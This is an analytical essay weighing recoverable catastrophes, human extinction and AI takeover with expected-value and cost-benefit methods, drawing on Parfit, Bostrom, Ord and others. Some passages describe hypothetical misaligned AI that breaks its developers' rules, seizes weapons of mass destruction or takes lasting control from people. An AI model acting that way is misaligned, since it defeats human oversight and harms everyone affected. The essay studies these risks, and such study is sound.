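# Weighing recoverable catastrophes, human extinction and AI takeover against each other

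## The outcomes being compared and the shape of the calculation

Some global catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild, while others would kill everyone or leave people alive in a world they no longer control. Comparing them means estimating how likely each one is and how much it would destroy. Advanced AI has made the comparison a practical matter, because it might make some catastrophes less likely and others more likely. A system far more capable than any person could help governments avoid a nuclear war or stop an engineered pandemic. It could also be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers and the public did not intend, and permanently take control away from people. Deciding whether to accept some risk of such a takeover in return for less risk of war and disease requires a net-risk calculation, which compares the total expected harm of two courses of action, counting the risks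 each adds and removes.

Some people already argue publicly for accepting the risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, found five speakers making a version of this argument. They said that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change threaten humanity, and that superintelligent AI (AI well beyond the best human minds) would be able to neutralise those threats.

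The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that both building superintelligence and forgoing it are risky. Without it, humanity still runs some risk of destroying itself, and he expects that risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear. Building it would bring new dangers, but an aligned system (one that pursues the intended goals) could advise on the consequences of world-scale decisions, help states coordinate to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. Without the operation, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, which accumulates over time. The operation concentrates a large risk in one afternoon but offers many healthy years if it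 succeeds.

Bostrom's conclusion that moving fairly quickly is often worth even a high chance of catastrophe is sharply contested. Olle Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper also answers a narrower question than the one above, because it counts only the interests of people alive today, for whom much of the gain would be longer and healthier lives. In a note on the forum version, Bostrom explained that he had also meant to cover the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but had put it off to future work that "might never get done". The surgery analogy therefore describes the structure of the choice well but doesn't settle whether AI would lower the total danger to humanity.

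### Four outcomes

A **recoverable catastrophe** is a global disaster after which survivors could rebuild an advanced civilisation. The standard case is a nuclear war that kills most people and wrecks industry but leaves scattered populations with farmland and libraries. It is the only one of the four outcomes that allows for recovery by definition, though recovery isn't guaranteed. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, describes a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. On the day after a nuclear war, nobody could tell whether it was a recoverable catastrophe or a permanent collapse of the kind Ord describes.

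**Extinction without a successor** means that all humans die and no AI or other civilisation they created survives them. An asteroid too large to deflect would cause this. Humanity could not recover, although another intelligent species might one day evolve.

An **AI takeover** happens when misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over the future, whether or not people survive. In *Not all extinctions are equal*, Fırat Akova (2026) describes an AI system that breaks its developers' rules, seizes weapons of mass destruction and accidentally annihilates humanity. He doesn't say whether the AI system keeps running afterwards. If it does, this is a takeover, but if the weapons also destroy the machines, it is extinction without a successor.

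Takeovers need not be violent or even fatal. Ord compares humanity's possible position to that of chimpanzees, an intelligent species whose fate depends on humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow loss of human control, cites Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children", a scenario in which civilisation keeps growing while competition optimises human consciousness away. If people won back control after a brief or partial loss, that loss would not count as a takeover here, because the definition requires it to be lasting.

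In a **suffering-dominated future**, suffering outweighs whatever is good, making the future worse than none at all. Derek Parfit (1984) imagined one called "Hell Three", where sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing and have made suicide impossible. He invented it to refute a principle about average wellbeing, not as a forecast, but it illustrates what a life worth less than nothing might be. Such a future can end, since tyrannies fall, unless it is locked in, meaning that its values, institutions or distribution of power have become effectively permanent. Ord's "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime rules the whole planet and nobody can escape it, is locked in this way, and would be suffering-dominated if the lives in it were bad enough.

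An AI takeover could lead to a future dominated by suffering. To avoid double counting, such cases count only as suffering outcomes, and "AI takeover" refers to all other takeovers.

Akova argues that how people die can matter a great deal in ranking these outcomes. He separates the value of extinction itself from the value of the process that leads to it, and asks how much people suffer, whether they consent, and whether the result can be reversed. He finds that misaligned AI, nuclear war and an asteroid would all involve high suffering and no consent, and would all be irreversible. The ranking of the disasters compared here therefore depends mostly on what comes afterwards. Akova also accepts that the ranking can flip, writing that extinction is no longer something to prevent if the future would be bad on balance.

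Irreversibility is a practical problem as well as a moral one. As Ord points out in the interview, societies normally learn to manage a danger by making mistakes and studying what went wrong, but nobody gets a second attempt after an existential catastrophe (roughly, an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have held). There is therefore little evidence about how likely these events are.

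### Parfit's two wars

The best-known comparison of a recoverable catastrophe with extinction comes from the last pages of Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. He asks readers to consider three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Everyone agrees that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit asks which difference is larger, and he thinks most people would pick the one between peace and the 99% war. By number of deaths, they are right. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and the total war kills only 80 million more.

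Parfit believed that the step from the 99% war to the 100% war is "very much greater" than the step from peace to the 99% war, because of how long the future could be. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would fill less than half a second. A war that also killed the 80 million survivors would prevent the rest of that history.

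He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would see extinction as a vast reduction in possible happiness. Others think this sum matters little and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. They would agree because the highest achievements of those kinds probably lie in future centuries. How much worse the second war would be depends on the assumed size of the future. Matthew Rendall quotes an estimate of "something like a million times worse".

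Parfit's argument depends on two conditions that he did not defend. The first is that the survivors rebuild. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophical paper on the value of preventing existential catastrophes, retells his example with a recovery that takes centuries, a negligible delay over a billion years. But if the 80 million survivors and their descendants remained foragers until they died out, the 99% war would be nearly as bad as the war that killed everyone. The second condition is that the future is worth having. If it were Hell Three, losing it would be better. Parfit's list also omits the outcome that AI adds, in which humanity dies out or loses control and something else carries on.

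People weighed destruction against domination before they worried about AI. During the Cold War, they argued over whether it was better to be "red or dead", to live under Soviet rule or die in a nuclear war. Jeff McMahan (1986) objected that this was too narrow a basis for judging nuclear deterrence because it ignored people in other countries and, above all, the effects of nuclear war on future generations. Ignoring future generations would also distort a comparison between nuclear war and AI takeover, in a direction that depends on what one thinks each would leave for them.

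### Background risk and transition risk

The claim that AI could make humanity safer overall rests on a distinction between two kinds of risk. **Background risk**, also called state risk, accumulates for every year humanity stays in its present condition. **Transition risk**, or step risk, is the one-off danger of passing through a change. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* page traces the terms to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and illustrates background risk with asteroids. Unless people learn to deflect them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. The risk of nuclear war accumulates in much the same way as long as the arsenals exist.

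Suppose, for illustration, that the background risk of some catastrophe is 0.1% a year. The chance of escaping it for *n* years is then 0.999ⁿ, so the risk is about 9.5% over a century and about 63% over a thousand years. Suppose also that the transition carries a one-time risk of 5%. The background risk would reach 5% in about 51 years, so if the transition ended that risk permanently, anyone looking further ahead than 51 years would have some reason to go through with it.

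Background risk is therefore a reason to hurry. With transition risk, the right pace depends on whether waiting makes the transition safer. For AI it might, since researchers would have more time to work out how to align it.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese (2022) applies the distinction to superintelligence, treating its arrival as a spike of risk. He argues that cumulative risk would stop rising after the spike, either because a catastrophe had already happened or because an aligned system would remove the remaining dangers. He reasons that, by definition, an aligned system is not itself a danger and a superintelligent one is powerful enough to deal with everything else. His conclusion does not follow from the definitions alone, because the makers of an aligned system can intend to use it to win a war, and governments can ignore good advice about avoiding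 one. Bostrom's claim that advanced AI could "remove or reduce" other risks is easier to defend, and a net-risk calculation must include an estimate of how far the background risk would fall.

Background risk is part of the case for speeding up AI, but McAleese thinks the strongest argument comes from other transitions, such as the spread of synthetic biology to the point where almost anyone could start a pandemic. Aligned AI could help people through any transitions that come after it, whereas if AI arrives last, humanity faces the others unaided and then faces AI as well. He also stresses that rushing AI leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit.

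Economists have reached a related conclusion about technology in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that many analyses treat stagnation as perfectly safe, which it can't be if a risky technology already exists. Faster development can then lower the total risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. In the 2024 version, they argue that acceleration may raise the danger in each period and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. This supports Bostrom's denial of a risk-free baseline, but it is weaker support for hurrying AI in particular, since the 2024 result concerns an acceleration of all sectors together.

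### From probabilities to a ranking

To compare courses of action that lead to different mixtures of outcomes, the usual tool is **expected value**: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. With harms it works like this:

- A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 expected deaths.
- A 50% chance of 100 deaths: 0.50 × 100 = 50 expected deaths.

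The second danger is five times as likely and half as bad in expectation.

A net-risk calculation does the same with the four outcomes. The total for each course of action is the sum of every outcome's probability multiplied by how bad that outcome would be. The course with the smaller total is the less dangerous one. The example below uses invented numbers. It leaves out suffering-dominated futures for the moment, assumes that at most one of the outcomes happens, and sets the badness of extinction without a successor at 1.

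| Outcome | Badness | Probability if AI comes soon | Probability if AI is held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable catastrophe | 0.1 | 4% | 12% |
| Extinction without a successor | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| AI takeover | 1 | 6% | 1% |

Even with the probabilities in the table held fixed, the ranking depends on which outcomes are included and how bad each one is. Adding the probabilities alone gives 11% for having AI soon and 15% for holding it back, so AI soon looks safer. Multiplying each probability by badness first gives 7.4 points for AI soon and 4.2 for holding back, so holding back looks safer, because most of the risk that AI removes is of recoverable catastrophe. If an AI takeover would be only 0.3 times as bad as extinction, say because the AI systems would build something of value, the totals become 3.2 and 3.5, and AI soon looks safer again. But if AI coming soon also carries a 0.1% chance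 of a suffering-dominated future 50 times as bad as extinction, that adds 5 points to its total, more than everything else in that column, and holding back looks safer again.

Much writing on the subject leaves out the badness column. McAleese defines "total existential risk" as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time, and recommends delaying AI for as long as an extra year of alignment research lowers that probability by more than other sources raise it during the year. This method implies weights without stating them. Every existential catastrophe counts as 1, whether it leaves an empty planet, a planet run by machines or a planet full of misery. Other disasters count as 0, except to the extent that they make an existential one more likely, as McAleese thinks a great-power war would. In the table, the rule gives 7% against 3% and favours holding back, and it would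 do so however good or bad the future under AI was.

The shortcut is harmless for some purposes. *High risk, low reward* starts from a model in which every existential catastrophe is an extinction, and it argues in a footnote that relaxing this assumption would not make reducing existential risk more important. That may well be right for the paper's question, which is how much it is worth to lower the overall risk. But a decision about AI would trade one kind of catastrophe for another, so weighting them equally assumes an answer to the disputed question of how bad they are relative to each other.

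## Counting deaths, life-years and money

The simplest way to fill in the badness column is to count deaths. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people, and another event would kill everyone. By this count, extinction is 1.6 times as bad as the war. A 2% chance of the war means 100 million expected deaths (0.02 × 5 billion), while a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million, so the war is the greater danger. The ordinary units of risk policy give the ratio of 1.6, but anyone persuaded by Parfit would put it far higher.

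### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The figure of 5 billion comes from models of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years, causing crops to fail. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could wipe out humanity, cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people, and one between India and Pakistan over 2 billion. In their model of the larger war, 4,400 warheads send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The explosions kill 360 million people. Crop production, measured in calories, falls by about 90% at its lowest point, and by the end of the second year about 5.3 billion people have no food. The model uses the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion, so that is roughly 80% of humanity. The same share of 8 billion would be 6.4 billion, and extinction would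 then be only 1.25 times as bad as the war.

Those deaths depend on politics as well as climate. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food. A smaller war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot would still leave enough food for everyone if people ate the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared the food evenly across the world. That would be hard for governments to arrange after a nuclear war.

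The main scientific dispute is over how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), researchers largely agree that a large amount there would cool the planet substantially. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally doubt it. Ross suspects that institutional interests shape the laboratories' position, but accepts that some criticism of the civilian work is fair. The extinction review contrasts Xia's estimate with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot and milder effects. But Reisner's team modelled a regional war, so their result doesn't directly refute the figure for a war between the United States and Russia.

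The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. It ran no models and gave no death toll. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn, what the fires would emit and how societies would respond. It judged that a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and its large scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a paper on emergency diets, uses the larger soot figure of 150 million tonnes but similarly treats it as one possible outcome among many. Ross expects a United Nations panel to publish its assessment in 2027.

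Five billion deaths is a defensible figure for a very bad nuclear war, but too high for nuclear wars in general. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites an estimate of 5.5 billion expected famine deaths from a war between the United States and Russia. Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower risk of severe nuclear winter and more success with emergency food than that estimate assumes, but he and Thornley still put the expected toll in the billions. A lower toll can reverse the ranking of nuclear war and extinction. If the war killed 2 billion people, a 2% chance of it would mean 40 million expected deaths, half as many as a 1% chance of extinction.

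### From deaths to dollars

A count of deaths gives a child and a ninety-year-old the same weight. Health economists often count lost years of life instead and adjust them for health. A **quality-adjusted life-year** (QALY) is one year in full health, and a year of illness counts as a fraction of one. Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence, which a later section covers, also counts years of life.

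QALYs slightly narrow the gap between the war and extinction, because they also count harm to survivors. If everyone alive has 40 healthy years left, extinction would mean a loss of 320 billion QALYs. The war would mean a loss of 200 billion through deaths, and another 24 billion if hunger and injury lowered the quality of the survivors' remaining years by a fifth. Extinction would then be about 1.4 times as bad as the war, rather than the 1.6 times found by counting only deaths.

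To compare such losses with the cost of preventing them, governments convert them into money using the **value of a statistical life**. This measures what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, not the price at which they would agree to die. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they accept for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

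If every life is given the same monetary value, converting deaths into money doesn't change the ranking, and the 2% chance of war is still 1.25 times as bad as the 1% chance of extinction. But people in rich countries can pay more for safety than people in poor ones. If a government valued lives by what people in each country would pay for safety, or counted only its own citizens, its ranking would depend on where people died.

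The economist Charles Jones applied the same method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones calculates that if the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

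Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds Jones's core result hard to dispute but points out that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. Jones's quick calculation also extrapolates well beyond the evidence. Surveys and wage data typically concern risks of around 1 in 10,000, and he multiplies the result by a hundred to value avoiding a 1-in-100 risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the larger one.

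### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should spend more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if it counts only American lives. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the world population to stay below 9 billion until 2035. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade is therefore about 1% (5/9 × 1.85%), about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

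They then propose a package of precautions. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

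1. A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it by 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes the test on deliberately cautious assumptions. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs. The choice of unit matters under the cautious assumptions, because valuing life-years at $100,000 per QALY instead gives about $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

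The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of possible versions of this decade and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of every thousand. They have no data to support this judgement, but on their $646 billion calculation, the package would still break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points.

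Ord's estimate of AI risk matters more for comparing AI with war. He puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 10%, but such a catastrophe need not kill anyone. Shulman and Thornley include this 10% in their estimate of the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so they assume that AI catastrophes would almost always kill that many. Without AI, their total for the century would be about 8% instead of 17%.

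### What severity thresholds hide

Forecasters often use a threshold instead of estimating a death toll. Shulman and Thornley use 5 billion deaths, but the forecasts they cite use several other thresholds. Participants on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. If that happened, they gave a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause, which implies a 7.6% chance of such a pandemic. The median participant at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 1 billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction.

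Thresholds make forecasts easier to check but lose information about size. With 8 billion people alive, a plague that killed 800 million and one that killed everybody would both meet a threshold of 10% of humanity, while one that killed 700 million wouldn't. In the 2008 survey, the probability of a pandemic causing extinction was a fifth of the probability of one killing more than a billion people, so most of the larger probability comes from pandemics with survivors.

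Thresholds can also make useful precautions look worthless. If emergency food supplies reduced the death toll of a nuclear war from 7 billion to 5.5 billion, they would save 1.5 billion lives without changing the probability of a "global catastrophe" as Shulman and Thornley define it.

### Losses that a death count misses

In a count of deaths, an AI takeover that killed nobody would score zero, however completely people lost control of their future. Counting life-years wouldn't change that, and counting QALYs would do so only if the takeover damaged people's health. The choice of measure can change which risk ranks higher. Suppose a full-scale nuclear war kills 5 billion people. Ord's 5% chance of one then means 250 million expected deaths. His 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI means 800 million if every such catastrophe kills all 8 billion people. But if fewer than about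 31% of them killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, nuclear war would have the higher expected death toll. If only existential catastrophes count, AI ranks far higher, because Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes one at 0.1%, a hundredth of his figure for AI.

People who are never born also count for zero, and moral theories differ on whether they should. Even if an agency decided to count them, discounting would give most of them almost no weight. A death a century from now counts for about 1/870 of a death today at a discount rate of 7% a year, and about 1/19 at 3%.

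The death count also doesn't measure recovery. A war that killed 5 billion people would have the same death toll whether or not the other 3 billion rebuilt. Scouras (2019) argues in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that nuclear war could set civilisation back by centuries, but that in every credible scenario some people would survive to repopulate the Earth. If he is right, Parfit's argument that extinction would be far worse applies to nuclear war too.

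### Why governments might use these units anyway

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their main calculation. They think a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future people would demand too much of present ones. It could justify higher taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care in return for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would reject it. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, starts from what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety. American presidents have required agencies to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration, and courts have struck down rules when agencies ignored its results. It also doesn't require anyone to guess how long humanity will last or how good its future will be.

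They also argue that governments would lose little by using this test, because the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass it, and each extra measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research that halved the chance of spreading would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If a monitoring system had already halved the chance of a catastrophe after spreading, the same research would reduce the total risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

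The calculation can still include concern for the distant future if citizens are willing to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could live and later rebuild. Public attitudes may be open to persuasion. In one survey they cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers asked people to suppose that future lives would be much better than present ones.

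Estimates in these units still depend on guesses about the near future, though not the far future. Scouras describes a 2005 survey that asked experts for the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0% to 100%. He adds that analysts often can't tell whether a precaution would help. Smaller arsenals, for example, would make a nuclear war less deadly but might also weaken deterrence and make war more likely.

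Shulman and Thornley's argument holds despite much of this uncertainty because their package aims to lower the risks from war, disease and AI together, so they never have to trade one danger against another. A government that hastened AI to prevent wars would have to make that trade. If it counted only deaths, it would accept any risk of a bloodless takeover in return for even a slightly smaller chance of war.

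## Measuring the loss of humanity's long-term potential

A death count leaves out humanity's long-term potential, the value its future could still hold if no existential catastrophe happens. Measuring that potential requires assigning a number to a whole future and placing a war, human extinction and an AI takeover on the same scale.

### The future as an area

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, pictures the future as a curve on a graph. Time runs along the horizontal axis, and the height of the curve, *v*(*t*), is the value humanity achieves at time *t*. For a classical utilitarian, that is the happiness existing at that moment minus the suffering. The total value of the future, *V*, is the area under the curve from now until humanity's end:

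*V* = ∫ *v*(*t*) d*t* = average value per year × number of years

A catastrophe changes the curve from some date onwards, and its cost is the area between the old curve and the new one.

The area could be enormous. A typical species lasts about a million years, or 10,000 centuries. If humanity lasted that long and future centuries were on average as good as this one, its future would be worth 10,000 times the present century. If they were ten times as good, it would be worth 100,000 times the present century.

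Extinction would destroy all of humanity's future value, while a recoverable catastrophe would destroy only part of it. Suppose a nuclear war reduced the value of human life to nothing for 1,000 years, after which civilisation carried on from where it had stopped. In a million-year future of constant value, the war would destroy a thousandth of the total. Permanent damage could easily be worse. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt everything but lived 1% less well for the rest of that future, the loss would be ten times as large.

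How much the delay reduces the value of humanity's future also depends on what would eventually end that future. Ord separates external causes, such as the death of the Sun, from ends that humanity brings on itself at some stage of its development. If the Sun's death would end humanity's future, the 1,000 years are lost permanently. But if people were going to destroy themselves with a technology they hadn't yet invented, a war that delayed the invention would also delay the end, and humanity would regain the lost years later.

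Adding up areas in this way requires value to be at least roughly a quantity and each part of it to belong to a particular time. The total view and some person-affecting views meet both conditions. A theory that ranks histories by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives does not meet the second, because the value of another happy century would depend on how happy the ancient Romans were. The method also leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, such as rules that nobody may break.

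Ord gives a year of happiness the same weight whenever it comes. If happiness were instead discounted at 3% a year, even an endless future at today's level would be worth only about 33 present years. He argues that the usual reasons for discounting apply to money, which richer future people need less, and not to wellbeing. He adds that in experiments, people are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit.

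### What counts as an existential catastrophe

For simplicity, Ord assumes that an existential catastrophe reduces the value of the future to zero, though he allows that up to about a tenth of that value might remain. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) examines more closely which catastrophes should count as existential and finds awkward cases for every obvious definition.

The simplest way to define the loss of humanity's long-term potential is as human extinction, though only premature extinction could count, since humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. Greaves also doesn't think the species itself is what matters. If intelligent, sentient AI systems replaced humans, or if machines without feelings created large numbers of beings who lived well, the result need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint. This definition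 also leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors stay at subsistence level forever, and a permanent world tyranny.

Another candidate definition of an existential catastrophe is any event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the future's value. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, which slightly alters who meets whom and therefore which children are born, and a century later this leads to a tyranny that never ends. Helping the stranger would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this odd, though not obviously fatal to the definition. The definition also means that people living under a new dictatorship couldn't be sure whether an existential catastrophe had happened, since the regime might still fall.

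Replacing value with expected value fixes that, because a regime that will very probably last forever destroys most of the expected value as soon as it takes power. But expected value also falls when people learn bad news. Greaves imagines a dictatorship whose AI technology makes it unbreakable, which only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out, everyone's estimate of the future's value collapses, so the discovery looks like the catastrophe. She proposes counting only the losses an event would cause, and ignoring what people would learn from it.

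Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential. If "potential" means the best future that remains possible, this definition wrongly excludes a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so no potential has been lost, even though the chance of reaching that future is now at most 1%. Greaves concludes that the concept of potential works only if it means expected value.

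Her own definition is an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She thinks 50% and 90% are both reasonable readings of "large". The word "permanently" excludes a hypothetical case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which history returns to normal. She excludes this case because nobody expects it to happen, but a net-risk calculation would still have to count so much suffering, whether or not the event met her definition.

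### A scale from extinction to the expected future

Greaves measures the fraction lost against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The same baseline gives a value scale for comparing all the outcomes. Extinction without a successor sits at 0, and the expected future without the catastrophe in question sits at 1. Any other outcome takes its place by this formula:

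value of outcome = (expected value after the outcome − expected value after extinction) ÷ (expected value without the catastrophe − expected value after extinction)

Suppose the world after extinction would contain 200 units of value, perhaps in the lives of other animals, and the expected future without a catastrophe would contain 1,200. The distance from 0 (extinction) to 1 (no catastrophe) is then 1,000 units. If a nuclear war would leave an expected 1,100 units, its **collapse loss**, *L*, is (1,200 − 1,100) ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. If a future under misaligned AI would contain 900 units, its **takeover value**, *m*, is (900 − 200) ÷ 1,000 = 0.7.

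*L* measures what is lost and *m* measures what is left, so the badness of a takeover is 1 − *m*, or 0.3 in this example. Extinction has a badness of 1, so a future 50 times as bad would have a badness of 50 and a value of −49. Estimates of *L* depend on what happens after a collapse, while estimates of *m* depend on what the AI systems would build.

This scale doesn't require a threshold for what counts as an existential catastrophe. A takeover with *m* = 0.3 destroys 70% of the future's expected value, so its badness in the calculation is 0.7 whether or not it counts as one. It would count under Greaves's 50% threshold but not under her 90% threshold.

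The scale has two weaknesses. If the expected future is no better than extinction, the distance from 0 to 1 is zero or negative, and the fractions stop making sense. What 1 represents also differs slightly between catastrophes, because a future without nuclear war still contains the risk of a takeover. If that risk is 10% and *m* is 0, a war with *L* = 0.1 destroys 0.09 of the value of a future free of both dangers. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about *L* and *m*.

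### Whether the future is all or nothing

If every possible future had a value close to 0 or close to 1, intermediate values of *L* and *m* would hardly matter, and it would be enough to add up the probabilities of existential catastrophe. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb along these lines, called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that it can give harmful advice. They divide the effect of an action *x*, compared with a baseline *b*, into two parts:

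effect of *x* = (*Pₓ* − *P_b*)*K_b* + *Pₓ*(*Kₓ* − *K_b*)

Here *P* is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The left-hand part is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand part, which Maxipok ignores, is the gain from making the future better if humanity avoids one.

Their main example is a choice about whether to create a strong world government. In it, small terrorist groups can build bioweapons that could kill everyone, which creates a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at every future time.

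- Without the government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.
- With the government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

The gain in survival is 0.01 and the loss in quality is 0.05, so the government makes the future worse by 0.04. Someone following maxipok would still choose the government, although on these numbers it would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

The result depends heavily on whether the authoritarian period is permanent. If it lasted 1,000 years of a million-year future, the loss would be 0.005% instead of 5%, and the world government would easily be the better choice. Like McAleese's method, the formula gives every existential catastrophe the same value. Replacing a 1% chance of extinction with a 1% chance of a takeover worth 0.05 would change neither part of the formula, although it would be a small improvement.

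Maxipok would be a sound guide if futures fell into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other nearly the best possible, and if no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. One argument for it is that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would keep improving until it reached, say, 90%. Very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves, so even those with only a weak wish to do good might eventually spend most of their wealth on it.

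MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or take steps to avoid learning it. People who did spend their wealth on ideals might choose the wrong ones, for example by building endless temples to a favoured god.

Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources were more than 1,000 times as good as almost any other likely use, since a future that missed it would then be worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence from human experience is thin and mixed. In one survey, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests a narrower range. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, but they reject a defence based on an upper limit to value, a question for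 moral theory.

Their more general objection applies even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. Different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If one group used a fifth of the resources perfectly and the others wasted theirs, the future would achieve about a fifth of its possible value. Helping the better group get a slightly larger share would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

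This is a convincing argument against the claim that intermediate futures can't happen. A weaker version of Dichotomy could survive it, which says that most of the arrangements that might become permanent would preserve either nearly all of the future's value or less than a tenth of it. And if thousands of groups divided space instead of a handful, their differences might average out, so that nobody today could change the total value much.

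MacAskill and Assadi respond to doubts that anything short of extinction has lasting effects. They argue that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against backups. Star systems may also be easier to defend than to attack, so the first division of space could last. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, but give no calculation.

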